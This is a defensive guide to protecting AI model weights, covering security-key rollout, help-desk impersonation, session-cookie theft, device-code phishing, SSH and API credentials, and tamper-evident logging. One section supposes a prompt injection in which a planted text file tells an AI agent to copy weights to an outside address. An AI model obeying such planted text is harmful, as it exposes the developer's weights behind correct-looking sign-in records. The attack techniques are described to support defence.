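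A developer's key rollout gives callers a believable excuse for phoning staff. In May 2026, shortly after the group began its calls, Microsoft began letting administrators run campaigns that prompt users to register passkeys. Before issuing any keys, the developer should tell staff where to register them and that nobody will phone to ask them to do so. Staff also need an agreed way to check that a caller works for the help desk, such as hanging up and dialling the number in the company directory.

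An attacker can call the help desk, pose as an engineer who has lost both keys before an urgent deadline, and ask for a temporary password. Knowing a manager's name or an employee number is weak proof of identity, because an intruder may have read both in a stolen mailbox. The help desk should call back on the number in the personnel record, never on a number the caller provides.

Before the help desk resets sign-in for an engineer with access to the weights, the engineer should either come to an office with identity documents or join a video call with a manager who knows them; a phone call should not be enough. A second member of staff should approve the reset, and the system should notify the engineer through every contact already on file. The help desk also needs explicit permission to refuse senior people, because otherwise an attacker will pose as one.

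### The rollout, step by step

The main risks in a rollout are removing the old sign-in methods too early, which locks people out, and leaving them in place so long that the keys protect very little. Moving the company over in small groups means each person has both the key and the old methods for only a few days.

1. **List the accounts by what they can reach.** Put identity provider administrators at the top, along with help desk staff, who can reset other people's accounts. Next come people who can reach the weights or the code that handles them, then everyone else. Include accounts outside the identity provider, such as the master account at a cloud company. List machine accounts separately.

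2. **Try the keys with a few people from the top of the list.** They will find the older programs that can't use a key. The developer can then replace those programs, put them behind the identity provider or block access to them.

3. **Set up two emergency administrator accounts.** Each gets its own keys, stored in separate safes. These accounts let the company back in if a faulty setting locks out every other administrator. Any use of them should raise an alert.

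4. **Check identity when handing over keys.** In an office, compare the person with their identity document and personnel record. For remote staff, post the key and send its PIN separately, then confirm the person's identity by video before activating the key. A key shows that the same holder has returned, so an impostor who receives one can pass every later sign-in.

5. **Register two keys per person in one sitting.** The engineer carries one and stores the other somewhere else. Without a spare, each lost key would lead to account recovery, which is exactly what attackers try to imitate. Record who received which keys and have the engineer sign in once with each.

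6. **Require keys at the identity provider.** Start by logging who still signs in another way, and contact those people. Then turn on the rule for the whole group on a date announced in advance.

7. **Remove the old methods.** Delete registered phone numbers, authenticator apps and push approvals from each account. Disable passwords where the system allows it, including separate passwords for mail programs and direct sign-in pages that bypass the identity provider. End all open sessions so that everyone has to return with a key.

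8. **Restrict later changes.** Adding a key should require an existing key and a company-managed laptop. A change to an administrator's keys should also need approval from a second administrator.

9. **Test the result.** Try the old password, the old code and the recovery page on accounts from each group, and ask a colleague to phone the help desk with a false story. Repeat this after any major change to the identity provider.

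A developer that stops after the second group has protected the weight storage from relay phishing, but not the research secrets in ordinary mail and document accounts.

### Contractors, travel, lost keys and departures

Contractors should receive the same keys under the same rules, and their accounts should close automatically after a set end date. The developer should issue these keys itself. If a contractor signs in through their own employer's identity provider, the developer depends on that employer's fallback sign-in methods. In that case, the developer should ask to see the settings for those methods or keep the contractor's account away from sensitive systems.

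A spare key kept at home, as is usually advised, can't help someone who is locked out abroad, so a traveller can take both keys and carry them separately. For a trip where someone might search a hotel room, the developer can issue the engineer a travel account without access to the weights and keep the engineer's normal keys at the office.

When an engineer loses a key, they should report it at once, without fear of punishment. The help desk removes the lost key from the account, and the engineer uses the spare to sign in and register a replacement. The security team then checks all sign-ins since the engineer last had the key. It should also end any open sessions, because removing a key doesn't necessarily close them. If both keys are lost, the engineer goes through the full identity check again.

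On an employee's last day, the company disables the account at the identity provider, ends its sessions and deletes its key registrations. Collecting the physical keys is less urgent, because a key can't be used to sign in once its registration is deleted. Accounts outside the identity provider are easy to miss, which is another reason to include them in the first list. An employee who changes teams should also lose their old access, even though their keys stay valid.

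### OpenAI's Advanced Account Security

OpenAI offers its customers a strict version of these rules. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the setting for ChatGPT accounts on 30 April. The setting also covers Codex, the company's coding agent, when a user reaches it through the same sign-in. Users can choose any compatible security key or a software passkey. OpenAI then disables password sign-in and recovery by email or text message. It also alerts users to sign-ins and shortens sessions, so an intruder has less time to use a stolen one.

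OpenAI's user guide *Advanced Account Security* explains the setup. A user registers at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and saves a set of recovery keys. These are single-use secrets for someone who has lost their normal sign-in methods, and are different from security keys. OpenAI then signs the user out everywhere, so they must sign in again with a passkey or security key.

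After someone enters a valid recovery key, the account stays locked for 48 hours. The delay gives the real owner a chance to notice and respond if a thief has found the key, but it also makes an honest user wait. Support staff can't reset the password, add a sign-in method or turn the protection off, so an attacker gains nothing by deceiving them. But a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

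An employer doesn't have to be quite as strict as OpenAI, which can't easily verify the identity of a stranger who writes to support. A company can ask an employee to come to the office, so it can keep a recovery process run by people, provided that the process is as strict as the original handover of the key.

OpenAI doesn't offer Advanced Account Security for enterprise-managed accounts, so a developer has to make equivalent changes for its staff at its identity provider. Consumer ChatGPT users can turn the setting off, which brings back passwords, codes and email recovery, but employees should not be able to do this.

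OpenAI has made Advanced Account Security compulsory for some members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security specialists models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. The requirement took effect on 1 June 2026 for individual members with access to the most permissive models. Organisations could instead attest that their staff used phishing-resistant sign-in. This is only a statement by the organisation, so it is weaker than the cryptographic attestation a security key provides.

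The June rule still allowed software passkeys. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* announced a stricter rule requiring individual members to use hardware-backed passkeys from 1 September, and Yubico (2026) reported that day that it had taken effect. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that members who don't comply return to the normal level of model access. OpenAI's support page for the programme, now called Daybreak, gives existing individual users until 1 October to comply. The later date may be a grace period.

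OpenAI requires each member of the programme to have at least one physical key with current FIDO2 certification and a private key that can't leave the device. It verifies the key's model through attestation during registration, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Two models made by TrustKey are currently ineligible. A member who no longer has a qualifying key can lose access to the programme and must verify their identity again, with no guarantee of approval. An AI developer could use a similar automatic check to suspend access to model weights for any account without two registered hardware keys.

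However, the rule allows a member's second sign-in method to be another eligible passkey instead of a hardware key. If that passkey syncs and OpenAI accepts it for the same level of access, an attacker who takes over the member's cloud account can sign in without the hardware key. This matters mainly for people a capable attacker would target individually, including engineers with weight access. Those engineers should have two hardware keys and no other sign-in method.

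### Lockouts, accessibility and a budget for 1,000 staff

Most lockouts affect one person and end when they fetch the spare key. A faulty browser update or a wrong setting at the identity provider could lock out everyone at once, possibly during an intrusion that administrators need to stop. The emergency accounts are for this situation, and somebody should test them at least twice a year.

A tiny key that stays in a laptop's port suits many people, but someone with limited hand movement can find it difficult to touch or remove. A larger key, or one that works by tapping it against a phone, may be easier. Others may prefer a device-bound passkey in the laptop's own chip, unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The company should offer these choices when it first issues keys. If staff have to ask for an exception later, the easiest one to grant will often be a return to text-message codes.

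The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reports that OpenAI's users can buy a pair of Yubico keys for $68, less than half the retail price, which must therefore be above $136. These prices are only examples, since the discount is for OpenAI account holders and a company buying 2,000 keys would negotiate its own price.

The budget below assumes that each enrolment takes half an hour for the employee and half an hour for an IT worker, and that each person's time costs the company $100 an hour. It also assumes 100 lost keys in the first year, each taking an hour of staff time to replace.

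| First-year cost | At $68 a pair | At $136 a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 keys for 1,000 staff | $68,000 | $136,000 |
| 1,000 hours for enrolment | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 replacement keys | $3,400 | $6,800 |
| 100 hours for replacements | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $181,400 | $252,800 |

This comes to roughly $180 to $250 per person, much of it for staff time. Even the higher total is about 0.3% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a leading developer to let some staff keep using passwords, though a small laboratory might use managed passkeys on existing laptops for people without sensitive access.

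The table leaves out postage, identity provider licences and the cost of replacing old software. It also leaves out the work of finding scripts that sign in with an employee's password. Those scripts will fail when the password stops working, so they need separate credentials.

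## Protecting sessions, tokens and machine accounts after sign-in

A security key protects only the sign-in. An intruder who can't get past it can instead try to copy a session token from a signed-in laptop, or one of the stored secrets that programs use when no person is present.

### Sessions stolen from a signed-in engineer

CircleCI automatically builds and tests other companies' software, which requires it to hold many of their credentials. On 16 December 2022, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop, and the antivirus software missed it. According to CircleCI, the malware copied the cookie for a single sign-on session protected by two-factor authentication. The intruder used the cookie to pose as the engineer from another location.

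The engineer's job included creating access tokens for the live systems, so the intruder could reach some of those systems. The intruder explored them on 19 December and took customers' keys and tokens on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running program. The company began to investigate only after a customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December.

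CircleCI doesn't say which second factor the engineer used, but a security key wouldn't have helped, because the malware stole the session cookie after the engineer had legitimately signed in. An AI developer faces the same risk if one engineer's session can create credentials for the training cluster.

Attackers use malware to steal sessions, then bundle and sell the access they gain, according to Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), who work on Google's Chrome browser. Their paper, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, names LummaC2 as one family of such malware. The malware can take existing cookies or wait for the next sign-in. Ackerman and colleagues argue that software alone can't reliably prevent this, because advanced malware can read the same files and memory as the browser.

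A more recent case shows how many services one session can open under single sign-on. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers who have phoned or texted employees since May, posing as the IT help desk, and sent them to a fake sign-in page. In one intrusion, the attackers had a working session a minute after their first sign-in attempt. Within another 15 minutes, they had opened the company's list of applications, its mail and document services, and a portal for internal virtual desktops. Microsoft found no proof that they started a virtual desktop.

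These attackers appear to have used a relay page, which a security key would have blocked. But malware on an engineer's laptop could steal an equally useful session from someone who had signed in with a key.

### Short sessions and a fresh touch

The simplest defence is to make tokens expire sooner. Many services issue an access token, which gives access to the service and typically lasts about an hour, and a refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens for days or weeks. Shortening the refresh token's life makes users sign in more often, and OpenAI's Advanced Account Security shortens sessions for the same reason.

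At CircleCI, three days passed between the infection and the first known use of the intruder's access. A 12-hour session limit would have made a cookie copied on the first day useless by then, although malware still on the laptop could have copied the next one. Microsoft's attackers kept their sessions for only about an hour while they listed sensitive files, so no practical limit on a working engineer's session would have stopped them.

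In April 2026, Microsoft warned that revoking a user's sessions often cancels only the refresh tokens, so existing access tokens may work for up to another hour. Attackers often exploit that hour, and Microsoft advises temporarily disabling the whole account. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could move 4.5 terabytes of model weights in that time. The service in front of the weight storage should check with the identity provider at each request that the account is still active.

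The service that stores model weights should ask for a fresh touch of the security key before it releases a file. It would send a new challenge and release the file only after receiving a valid signature, which a thief using a stolen cookie on another machine can't produce. After an attack that used a stolen session, CircleCI added extra authentication steps for the few employees who kept access to its live systems, so that a stolen session would no longer be enough.

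RAND's option of requiring a new authentication after 60 seconds still leaves a minute in which malware on the engineer's laptop could make its own request. Tying each touch of the security key to one request for one named file is safer, though the malware could still try to trick the engineer into approving the wrong request.

### Device Bound Session Credentials

Google, working with Microsoft, has developed a way to make a copied cookie useless on another machine. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) tie a browser session to a private key in the computer's security chip:

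1. After the user signs in, Chrome creates a key pair in the chip and sends the public key to the site.
2. The site issues a cookie that expires soon.
3. To get the next cookie, Chrome has to prove to the site that it still holds the private key.
4. A thief can use a copied cookie until it expires but can't renew it, because the private key can't leave the chip.

Each session gets its own key pair, so sites can't use the keys to track a person from one site to another.

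DBSC became publicly available in Chrome for Windows in April 2026. Ackerman and colleagues give the version as Chrome 146, while Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives 145. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that DBSC was on by default for Google Workspace users on Windows. As of April, support for macOS, which many engineers use, was due in a later release, according to Ackerman and colleagues.

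Google reports a significant reduction in session theft among protected sessions but gives no figures. The design supports this claim for cookies stolen and used on other machines, but it doesn't stop malware that stays on the laptop and uses the engineer's own browser.

DBSC also can't replace a security key. In a relay attack, the attacker's software performs the sign-in, so the attacker holds the session from the start and any binding would tie it to the attacker's own machine. The security key has to stop the relay before DBSC can protect the session.

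Each site has to add DBSC to its own servers, so a protected session at the identity provider doesn't automatically protect the sessions it opens elsewhere. Google is working on carrying the binding through single sign-on. Until that works, a thief could still copy the cookie of an unprotected code repository or internal dashboard. DBSC covers only browser cookies, so it doesn't protect the tokens that engineers' command-line tools keep in files on the laptop. Google also plans to let sites bind a session to an existing hardware key.

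These measures all assume that only the identity provider can issue valid tokens. That assumption failed in the 2023 attack on Microsoft, when intruders forged valid tokens.

### Device-code phishing

A television or printer has no convenient way to accept a password. It can instead show a short code, which its owner enters on a phone or laptop to sign the device in. Device-code phishing abuses this feature. In the campaign that Microsoft analysed in April 2026, the attack worked as follows:

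1. The target clicks a link in an email, for example about an invoice or a shared file.
2. The attacker's server requests a device code from Microsoft. The page displays the code, often copies it to the target's clipboard, and offers a button that opens Microsoft's genuine device sign-in page.
3. The target pastes the code there. Someone who isn't signed in enters a password and second factor. Someone who is already signed in only has to confirm.
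4. The attacker's page checks every three to five seconds whether the target has finished. Once the target has, the attacker's server holds an access token for the account.

The origin check described earlier doesn't help, because the target is on Microsoft's real site. If Microsoft asks for a security key, the browser passes the request to the key, which returns a valid signature. The key can't show that the device waiting for the token belongs to somebody else. An engineer who signed in that morning might not even need to touch the key.

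Device codes expire after 15 minutes. Older campaigns often put the code in the email, so the attack failed if the target read the message too late. Requesting the code only when the target clicks removes this problem. Microsoft (2025) described a group it calls Storm-2372 that sent fake Teams meeting invitations to get people to enter device codes. The 2026 campaigns automated far more of the work.

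Information Age's *Australian Microsoft users warned of code phishing threat* reports that the security company Barracuda counted more than seven million device-code attacks in four weeks of spring 2026. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, and it counted attempts rather than stolen accounts. The evidence of harm is better for EvilTokens, a phishing service that launched in February. Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that the service affected over 10,000 organisations.

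EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join, plus a recurring $500 fee. That is well within the $10,000 budget RAND assumes for attackers at level 2, the first level at which it calls for hardware keys. A developer could meet that requirement and still be open to an attack that those attackers can rent. The service also included an AI chatbot that summarised stolen mail and identified people to impersonate. A similar tool could search a researcher's mailbox for unpublished methods.

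In September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 of the service's websites, and London police arrested two men. Microsoft expects others to copy the service. The attackers behind the help desk calls Microsoft described also use device codes. They tell an employee that a passkey needs updating, then get the employee to approve a code. Biometric Update's *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* notes that Microsoft reports no stolen passkeys in these attacks.

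Some attackers register a new device on the account within ten minutes, which gives them a longer-lasting token. WindowsForum's *Entra ID Device-Code Phishing Campaign Registers 468 Rogue Devices, Survives Password Resets* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found 468 rogue devices registered across 305 organisations that it monitors. Changing the password may not end this access, so administrators should delete the device and revoke its sessions.

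Requiring multi-factor authentication before someone adds a device may not stop an attacker from registering one with a phished token. Wiz's *How to Spot and Stop Rogue Device Joins* explains that the token already records that the victim completed the authentication. The company can instead accept registrations only from its own network or from machines it manages.

### Blocking the device-code flow

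The direct remedy is to stop the identity provider from accepting device codes. Giving everyone a security key doesn't do this, as Huntress' *What is Device Code Phishing?* points out, so an administrator has to block device code sign-ins separately. In Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, the setting is in Conditional Access, a set of rules about which sign-ins to allow.

Microsoft's *Block authentication flows with Conditional Access policy* recommends blocking device code flow as completely as possible. Administrators should start in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* warns that a block can interfere with registering genuine devices. Huntress also found that about a quarter of the customers who had paid for Conditional Access had not set it up.

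AI developers may need device codes because their engineers often work on remote servers that have no browser, where a command-line tool may offer a code as the easiest way to sign in. An engineer could instead sign in on a laptop and pass a short-lived token to the server. If the company must still allow device codes, it should limit the exception to named people and applications.

Entra records how each session began, which reduces the risk of making exceptions to a block on device-code sign-in. Microsoft calls this protocol tracking. If a company allows device codes only for its document service, the session stays marked when its tokens renew, and Entra still blocks attempts to use it elsewhere. Entra's rules govern only its own tokens, so a code-hosting or cloud service with its own device-code sign-in needs a separate restriction.

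### SSH keys held on a security key

Engineers usually reach the machines of a training cluster through SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login. An SSH login often relies on a private key stored in a file on the engineer's laptop. Malware can copy this file as easily as a cookie, and the copy works until someone removes the matching public key from the server. A passphrase protects the file only until the malware records the engineer typing it.

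OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, can keep the private key on a FIDO2 security key instead of on the laptop. The file on the laptop then contains only a reference that is useless without the device. By default, each new login requires a touch, and the server can also require a PIN. SSH ties each signature to one connection (channel binding), so an impostor can't relay it to the real server.

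The developer also has to delete the old public keys from every server, or a copied private key file will still work. Once a connection is open, malware on the laptop may be able to send commands through it without another touch of the security key. Some engineers forward their login agent, a program that signs on their behalf, to the remote server. An intruder on that server could request a signature from the agent, and the engineer might mistake the unexpected touch request for a routine one. Sending everyone through one guarded entry server, with agent forwarding switched off, reduces the number of servers where old keys must be deleted and the chance of such a request.

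### API keys and secrets in code

An API key is a long string that a program sends with its requests to prove that it is allowed to use a service. Anyone with a copy can usually use the service from anywhere, and many API keys have no expiry date. A developer who has left a key in code has to cancel it at the service that issued it, because the repository's history keeps the key even after the line is deleted.

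CircleCI's experience shows how much work that can involve. It took from 31 December to 7 January to replace its customers' GitHub tokens, partly because GitHub limits how fast a program can make such requests. CircleCI told customers to assume that the intruder had every secret they had stored. It couldn't tell whether anyone had used the secrets, because that would have happened on other companies' systems. When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported unauthorized access to those systems.

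CircleCI now advises customers to avoid storing long-lived credentials and to use OpenID Connect tokens where possible. These are one form of workload identity, in which a program proves what it is each time it runs. For a training job, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The system that starts the job gives it a signed statement naming the job and the project it belongs to.
2. The job sends the statement to the cloud company's token service.
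3. The token service checks the signature and looks up what that job may do.
4. It returns a token that expires after, say, an hour. The job repeats the exchange for as long as it runs.

The code contains no permanent secret, so an intruder who steals the repository finds nothing to reuse. A stolen token soon expires. The protection is weaker against someone who controls the machine, because they can request new tokens as the job does. An intruder who can edit the training code can misuse the job's access through that code.

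A token's permissions matter as much as its expiry. A training job needs to read its data, save its progress and read those saved files after a crash. It doesn't need to read other models' weights or contact arbitrary internet addresses. The rule at the token service should name the exact project and code branch, because a rule that accepts any job from the company's repositories lets any programmer at the company obtain the token.

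Many of the rules that protect staff accounts also don't cover machine accounts. Microsoft notes that Conditional Access policies aimed at users don't block service principals, its term for the accounts that programs use. Those accounts need their own policies. Microsoft also advises companies to replace service accounts in scripts with managed identities, whose credentials the cloud platform handles. If an older tool still needs an API key, the developer can restrict the key to known network addresses and replace it on a schedule.

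### AI agents with an employee's permissions

An AI agent on an engineer's laptop often has the same access as the engineer's terminal, including cloud tokens, repositories and open SSH connections. It can start after the engineer signs in with a security key and keep running for hours. Requiring a touch of the key for every action would remove most of the agent's benefit.

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes the same difficulty for programs that call OpenAI's restricted models. Requiring a hardware key for every call means a person has to be present, which limits automation, but if one authentication covers many calls, an attacker can steal the session. An agent's session can be misused without being stolen.

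Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a test of a new model failed. The agent needs to read a result file, so the engineer touches the key. The same folder contains a text file where an attacker has written instructions for AI agents to copy the weights to an outside address. If the agent follows the instructions and the engineer's session allows the copying, the sign-in records will still look correct.

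The touch shows that someone was present. It doesn't prove that they understood the request, and it doesn't indicate what the agent will do next. Someone who approves forty requests a day may stop reading them, just as people give in to repeated push prompts.

A developer can give an AI agent its own identity and a short-lived token that also names the employee it works for. The token might let the agent read one repository and propose changes, but not access the model weights. The services have to enforce these limits, because the agent could misread an instruction in its prompt or follow an attacker's text instead. The separate identity also lets reviewers distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's in the logs.

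If an agent needs a weight file, the storage service can ask the engineer to touch a security key to authorize access to that file for one approved destination. Showing the request on a separate phone would be safer than showing it on the engineer's laptop, where the agent or malware may be able to change the display. The agent could still leak anything its permissions allow it to read and send.

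### Access routes into a training cluster

The table assumes that the developer has removed the fallback methods at the identity provider.

| Access route | Does a security key protect it? | Other control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser sign-in through the identity provider | Yes, against fake pages | A managed laptop free of malware |
| Session cookie copied to another machine | No | Short sessions and DBSC; a fresh touch for sensitive actions |
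| Device code approved on the genuine site | No | A block on the device-code flow; limits on registering devices |
| Command-line token stored on a laptop | No | Short expiry; a check that the account is still active |
| SSH login with a private key in a file | No | Replacement with a key held on a security key |
| SSH login with a private key on a security key | Yes, for each new login | Protection for open connections; no agent forwarding |
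| API key found in code | No | Cancellation of the key; workload identity |
| Training job with its own workload identity | No | Narrow permissions; control over who can change or start the job |
| AI agent working in an employee's session | Only at sign-in or a requested touch | A separate identity with limited permissions |
| Direct reading of weights by an employee | Yes, if each request needs a touch | A trustworthy display of the request; controls against misuse by insiders |

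## Recording access so that the record can be trusted

An intruder with a stolen session or an approved device code can work inside a developer's systems without needing a security key. To find out what the intruder did, the developer needs logs covering every step from the sign-in to any transfer of the weights out of the network. It also needs to know that nobody has altered the logs.

The most useful public guidance comes from governments. In August 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* with international partners, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024).

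The US government also sets logging rules for its own agencies. The first set was memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). In May 2026, a shorter one, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), replaced it. CISA followed in August with a design guide called the Logging Reference Architecture. The memos don't bind private AI developers, but Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* points out that private security teams can also use the guide's checklists.

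### Events needed to reconstruct a theft

Vought requires agencies to log enough to establish who performed an operation, the network addresses at each end of a connection, and which items someone read, changed or destroyed. The logs must also show changes in privileges and how much data an incident affected. An AI developer would need at least six kinds of log to meet these requirements.

| Log | Events to record | What a reviewer can establish |
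|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Successful and failed sign-ins and the method used; security keys, passkeys and devices added or removed; account recovery | Who got in, how, and whether they left themselves a way back |
| Permissions | New accounts, roles and machine credentials; changes to who may read the weights | How an ordinary account gained access |
| Cloud administration | Copies of disks; reads of stored secrets; changes to network rules and logging settings | Whether someone prepared another route to the weights |
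| Weight storage | Every read, copy and listing of individual files, successful or not | Which model the intruder took, and how much of it |
| Cluster and SSH | Start and end of each session; use of administrator rights; who started each job; reads from the cluster's own disks | What happened between the sign-in and the theft |
| Outbound traffic | Source, destination, time and volume of each connection | Whether data left, and where it went |

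A theft may not appear in the weight storage log if the weights also exist somewhere else. A training job often copies them to the cluster's own disks, and the storage service does not record reads of that copy. The developer can have the cluster machines log reads in the folders that hold weights. An intruder could also copy a whole disk through the cloud company's administration tools and open the copy on another machine. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, ASD's ACSC companion to the 2024 guide, therefore lists disk copies among the Amazon cloud events worth watching.

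The developer should log the outgoing connections that the firewall allowed as well as those it blocked, because a successful theft would probably use an allowed connection.

Mail and document services need logs as well, because researchers keep unpublished methods there. For Google Workspace, ASD's ACSC lists events from mail, documents and Takeout, the feature for exporting an account's data.

### Logs that are off by default or cost extra

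A developer is more likely to lack a log of file reads than any other log. Cloud companies generally record administrative changes, such as a new account, automatically. But reads are far more numerous, so customers have usually had to turn on the read log themselves and pay for the volume. ASD's ACSC warns that cloud logging may not be on by default and that some applications have no log. In 2021, Young told agencies using Google's cloud to enable three settings, including "Data Read", which logs reads of stored data.

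Defaults and prices change and can differ between two storage services from the same company. A developer can check its setup by reading a harmless file in each place that holds weights, through every available route, then looking for the records. If a read leaves no record, stealing a model by the same route wouldn't leave one either.

A developer that collects every read may still send only some of them to its SIEM (security information and event management) system, the software that searches logs and raises alerts. In its list of logs to send, ASD's ACSC marks individual read and copy events in Amazon's file storage "Errors Only". This saves money on ordinary files, but an intruder with a working credential causes no errors when copying a model. The list also recommends sending all of Amazon's server access logs, which would cover successful reads, but a developer that follows only the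 line about read events could miss the theft. The SIEM should receive every read from storage that holds weights.

Software companies have also charged for security logs. Microsoft once reserved some records, including the log that exposed a 2023 intrusion into its email service, for customers on a more expensive licence. In 2024, CISA announced that US agencies would get the expanded logs whatever their licence and that Microsoft would raise the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. CISA says suppliers should provide high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. Until they do, a developer should check before an incident which records its licence includes, because an upgrade may not bring back events the service never recorded.

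### One checkpoint read, field by field

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. The invented record below shows an AI agent reading part of a checkpoint. Most of the record's fields follow the 2021 memo's minimum list, which ASD's ACSC also recommends as a baseline.

| Field | Value | What a reviewer learns | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-05T02:14:07.318Z | When the read happened, to the millisecond | The order of events |
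| Event ID | 7f3a-000912 | That this is one distinct event | A way to tell a second read from a duplicate record |
| Action | object.read | That the account read the file and didn't delete or rename it | The type of harm |
| Account | eval-agent-17 | Which credential opened the file | Which credential to cancel |
| Acting for | j.meyer | Which employee the agent was working for | Whom to ask |
| Session ID | s-48c1 | Which sign-in or job this belongs to | The link to the identity provider's log |
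| Device | gpu-node-0417 | Which machine made the request | Which machine to examine |
| Source address | 10.20.4.17 | Where the storage service sent the data | The link to the network log |
| File and version | atlas-3/step-480000/part-0117, version 2 | Which part of which model | What the company has lost |
| Result | 200 (success) | That the service released the file | The difference between an attempt and a theft |
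| Bytes sent | 20,000,000,000 | That 20 gigabytes left the storage | The difference between a glance and a full copy |
| Program | bulk-copy/4.1 | Which software probably made the request | A hint that this wasn't the usual evaluation program |

The program name is the least reliable field, because the requesting software supplies it and an intruder can enter any name. The storage service can count the bytes itself.

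This record proves that the storage service sent 20 gigabytes to one cluster machine. To find out whether the data went further, a reviewer has to check the outbound traffic log for large transfers from 10.20.4.17 after 02:14. If many cluster machines share one public address, the reviewer also needs the table that shows which machine was using it at that moment. Young requires agencies to keep these tables, along with records of which device held which internal address.

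The session ID can also fail to identify a person. For example, an engineer may sign in and start a training job that reads the file under its own machine account. The read can then be traced to the engineer only if the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) recorded who started the job.

### How an intruder can blind a log

Someone with administrator rights over a system can usually turn off its logging, or delete or edit old entries. A subtler intruder might exclude one folder from the log, or shorten the retention period so that the system erases the evidence automatically. ASD's ACSC reports that some attackers change or delete logs on the machines they break into.

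Logs are also useful to an intruder. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, searches Windows logs for successful sign-ins. These records can show which accounts work on which machines. Staff should therefore be able to read only the logs they need for their jobs.

The first defence is to send each record immediately to a separate cloud account with its own administrators. Cluster machines can add records there but can't change or delete them. Nobody who runs the cluster should have administrator rights over the log account, because an attacker with one stolen login could then steal the weights and hide the theft. The log administrators need their own security keys and shouldn't log in through an identity provider that a cluster administrator can reconfigure.

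Write-once storage protects against a log administrator who turns dishonest or loses control of their account. Nobody can alter or delete a record until a set date. Some services let a sufficiently privileged account override this lock, so the developer has to choose a mode without an override. The drawback is that a password recorded by accident also stays in the log until that date. RAND asks for hardware protection of logs only at its level 4, but a developer can use separate accounts and write-once storage well before reaching that level.

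The developer also needs an alert when records stop arriving. Young requires one in near real time and expects the person responsible to investigate promptly. A quiet log can look like a disabled one, so each machine should send a short "still running" record every minute. This doesn't catch an intruder who excludes a single folder from logging. To detect that, a program can read a harmless test file in the weight storage every ten minutes and raise an alert if the record of that read doesn't appear.

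### Hash chains

Write-once storage prevents changes, while a hash chain reveals them. Each record gets a hash calculated from the record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is record number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ again joins two pieces of data. Changing one record changes its hash and every later hash.

Suppose a log contains three records: an account signs in at 02:10, reads a checkpoint at 02:14, and signs out at 02:31. An intruder changes the second record so that the account appears to have read a harmless test result. A checker then recalculates the chain from the start. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

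| Record | Hash stored at the time | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sign-in | 8a3f | 8a3f |
| 2. Checkpoint read, now altered | 51c0 | 19d4 |
| 3. Sign-out | e27b | 7b66 |

The first mismatch is at record 2, so the checker knows where the alteration begins. But anyone can calculate a hash, because H uses no secret. If the intruder can also overwrite the stored hashes, they can replace 51c0 with 19d4 and e27b with 7b66, and the forged chain will pass every check.

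Deleting the newest records is even easier. If the intruder removes record 3 and its hash, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, with no sign that record 3 existed. Deleting only record 2 would break the chain, because record 3's hash depends on record 2.

Both attacks fail if the developer regularly copies the latest hash and the number of records to a place the intruder can't reach, such as an account at a different cloud company. This copy is called an external anchor. If the anchor from 02:35 contains "3 records, e27b", a chain ending in 7b66 or containing only two records must have been altered. An intruder can still remove records that arrived after the last anchor, so a developer that anchors every minute risks losing about a minute of evidence.

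A hash chain can't restore the original record, so the developer needs a backup. It also can't reveal a record that was false from the start. An intruder who controls a cluster machine can make it send invented entries, and the chain will preserve them. The storage service's own log is harder to falsify this way because the service runs outside the cluster.

### Accurate clocks

Suppose the clock on the weight storage is five minutes slow. An intruder signs in at 02:10 and reads the checkpoint at 02:14, but the storage log records the read at 02:09. The read would appear to come before the sign-in, and a reviewer might blame whoever had used the account earlier.

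ASD's ACSC recommends that all systems take their time from the same trustworthy source, with backup sources available, and record it in Coordinated Universal Time. With a single time zone, reviewers don't have to convert between San Francisco and London time during an incident. Vought requires agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable source. The central log should also add each record's arrival time. If one machine's records always seem to arrive five minutes after the event, either its clock is wrong or something is delaying them.

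### How long to keep logs, and what it costs

The 2021 memo required agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. Vought writes that keeping so much data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memo sets a minimum of six months in which analysts can search the logs immediately and a year in which they can retrieve them after some preparation. It isn't entirely consistent, because its maturity scale requires six searchable months only at the top level, and agencies have to reach only the level below, which requires three.

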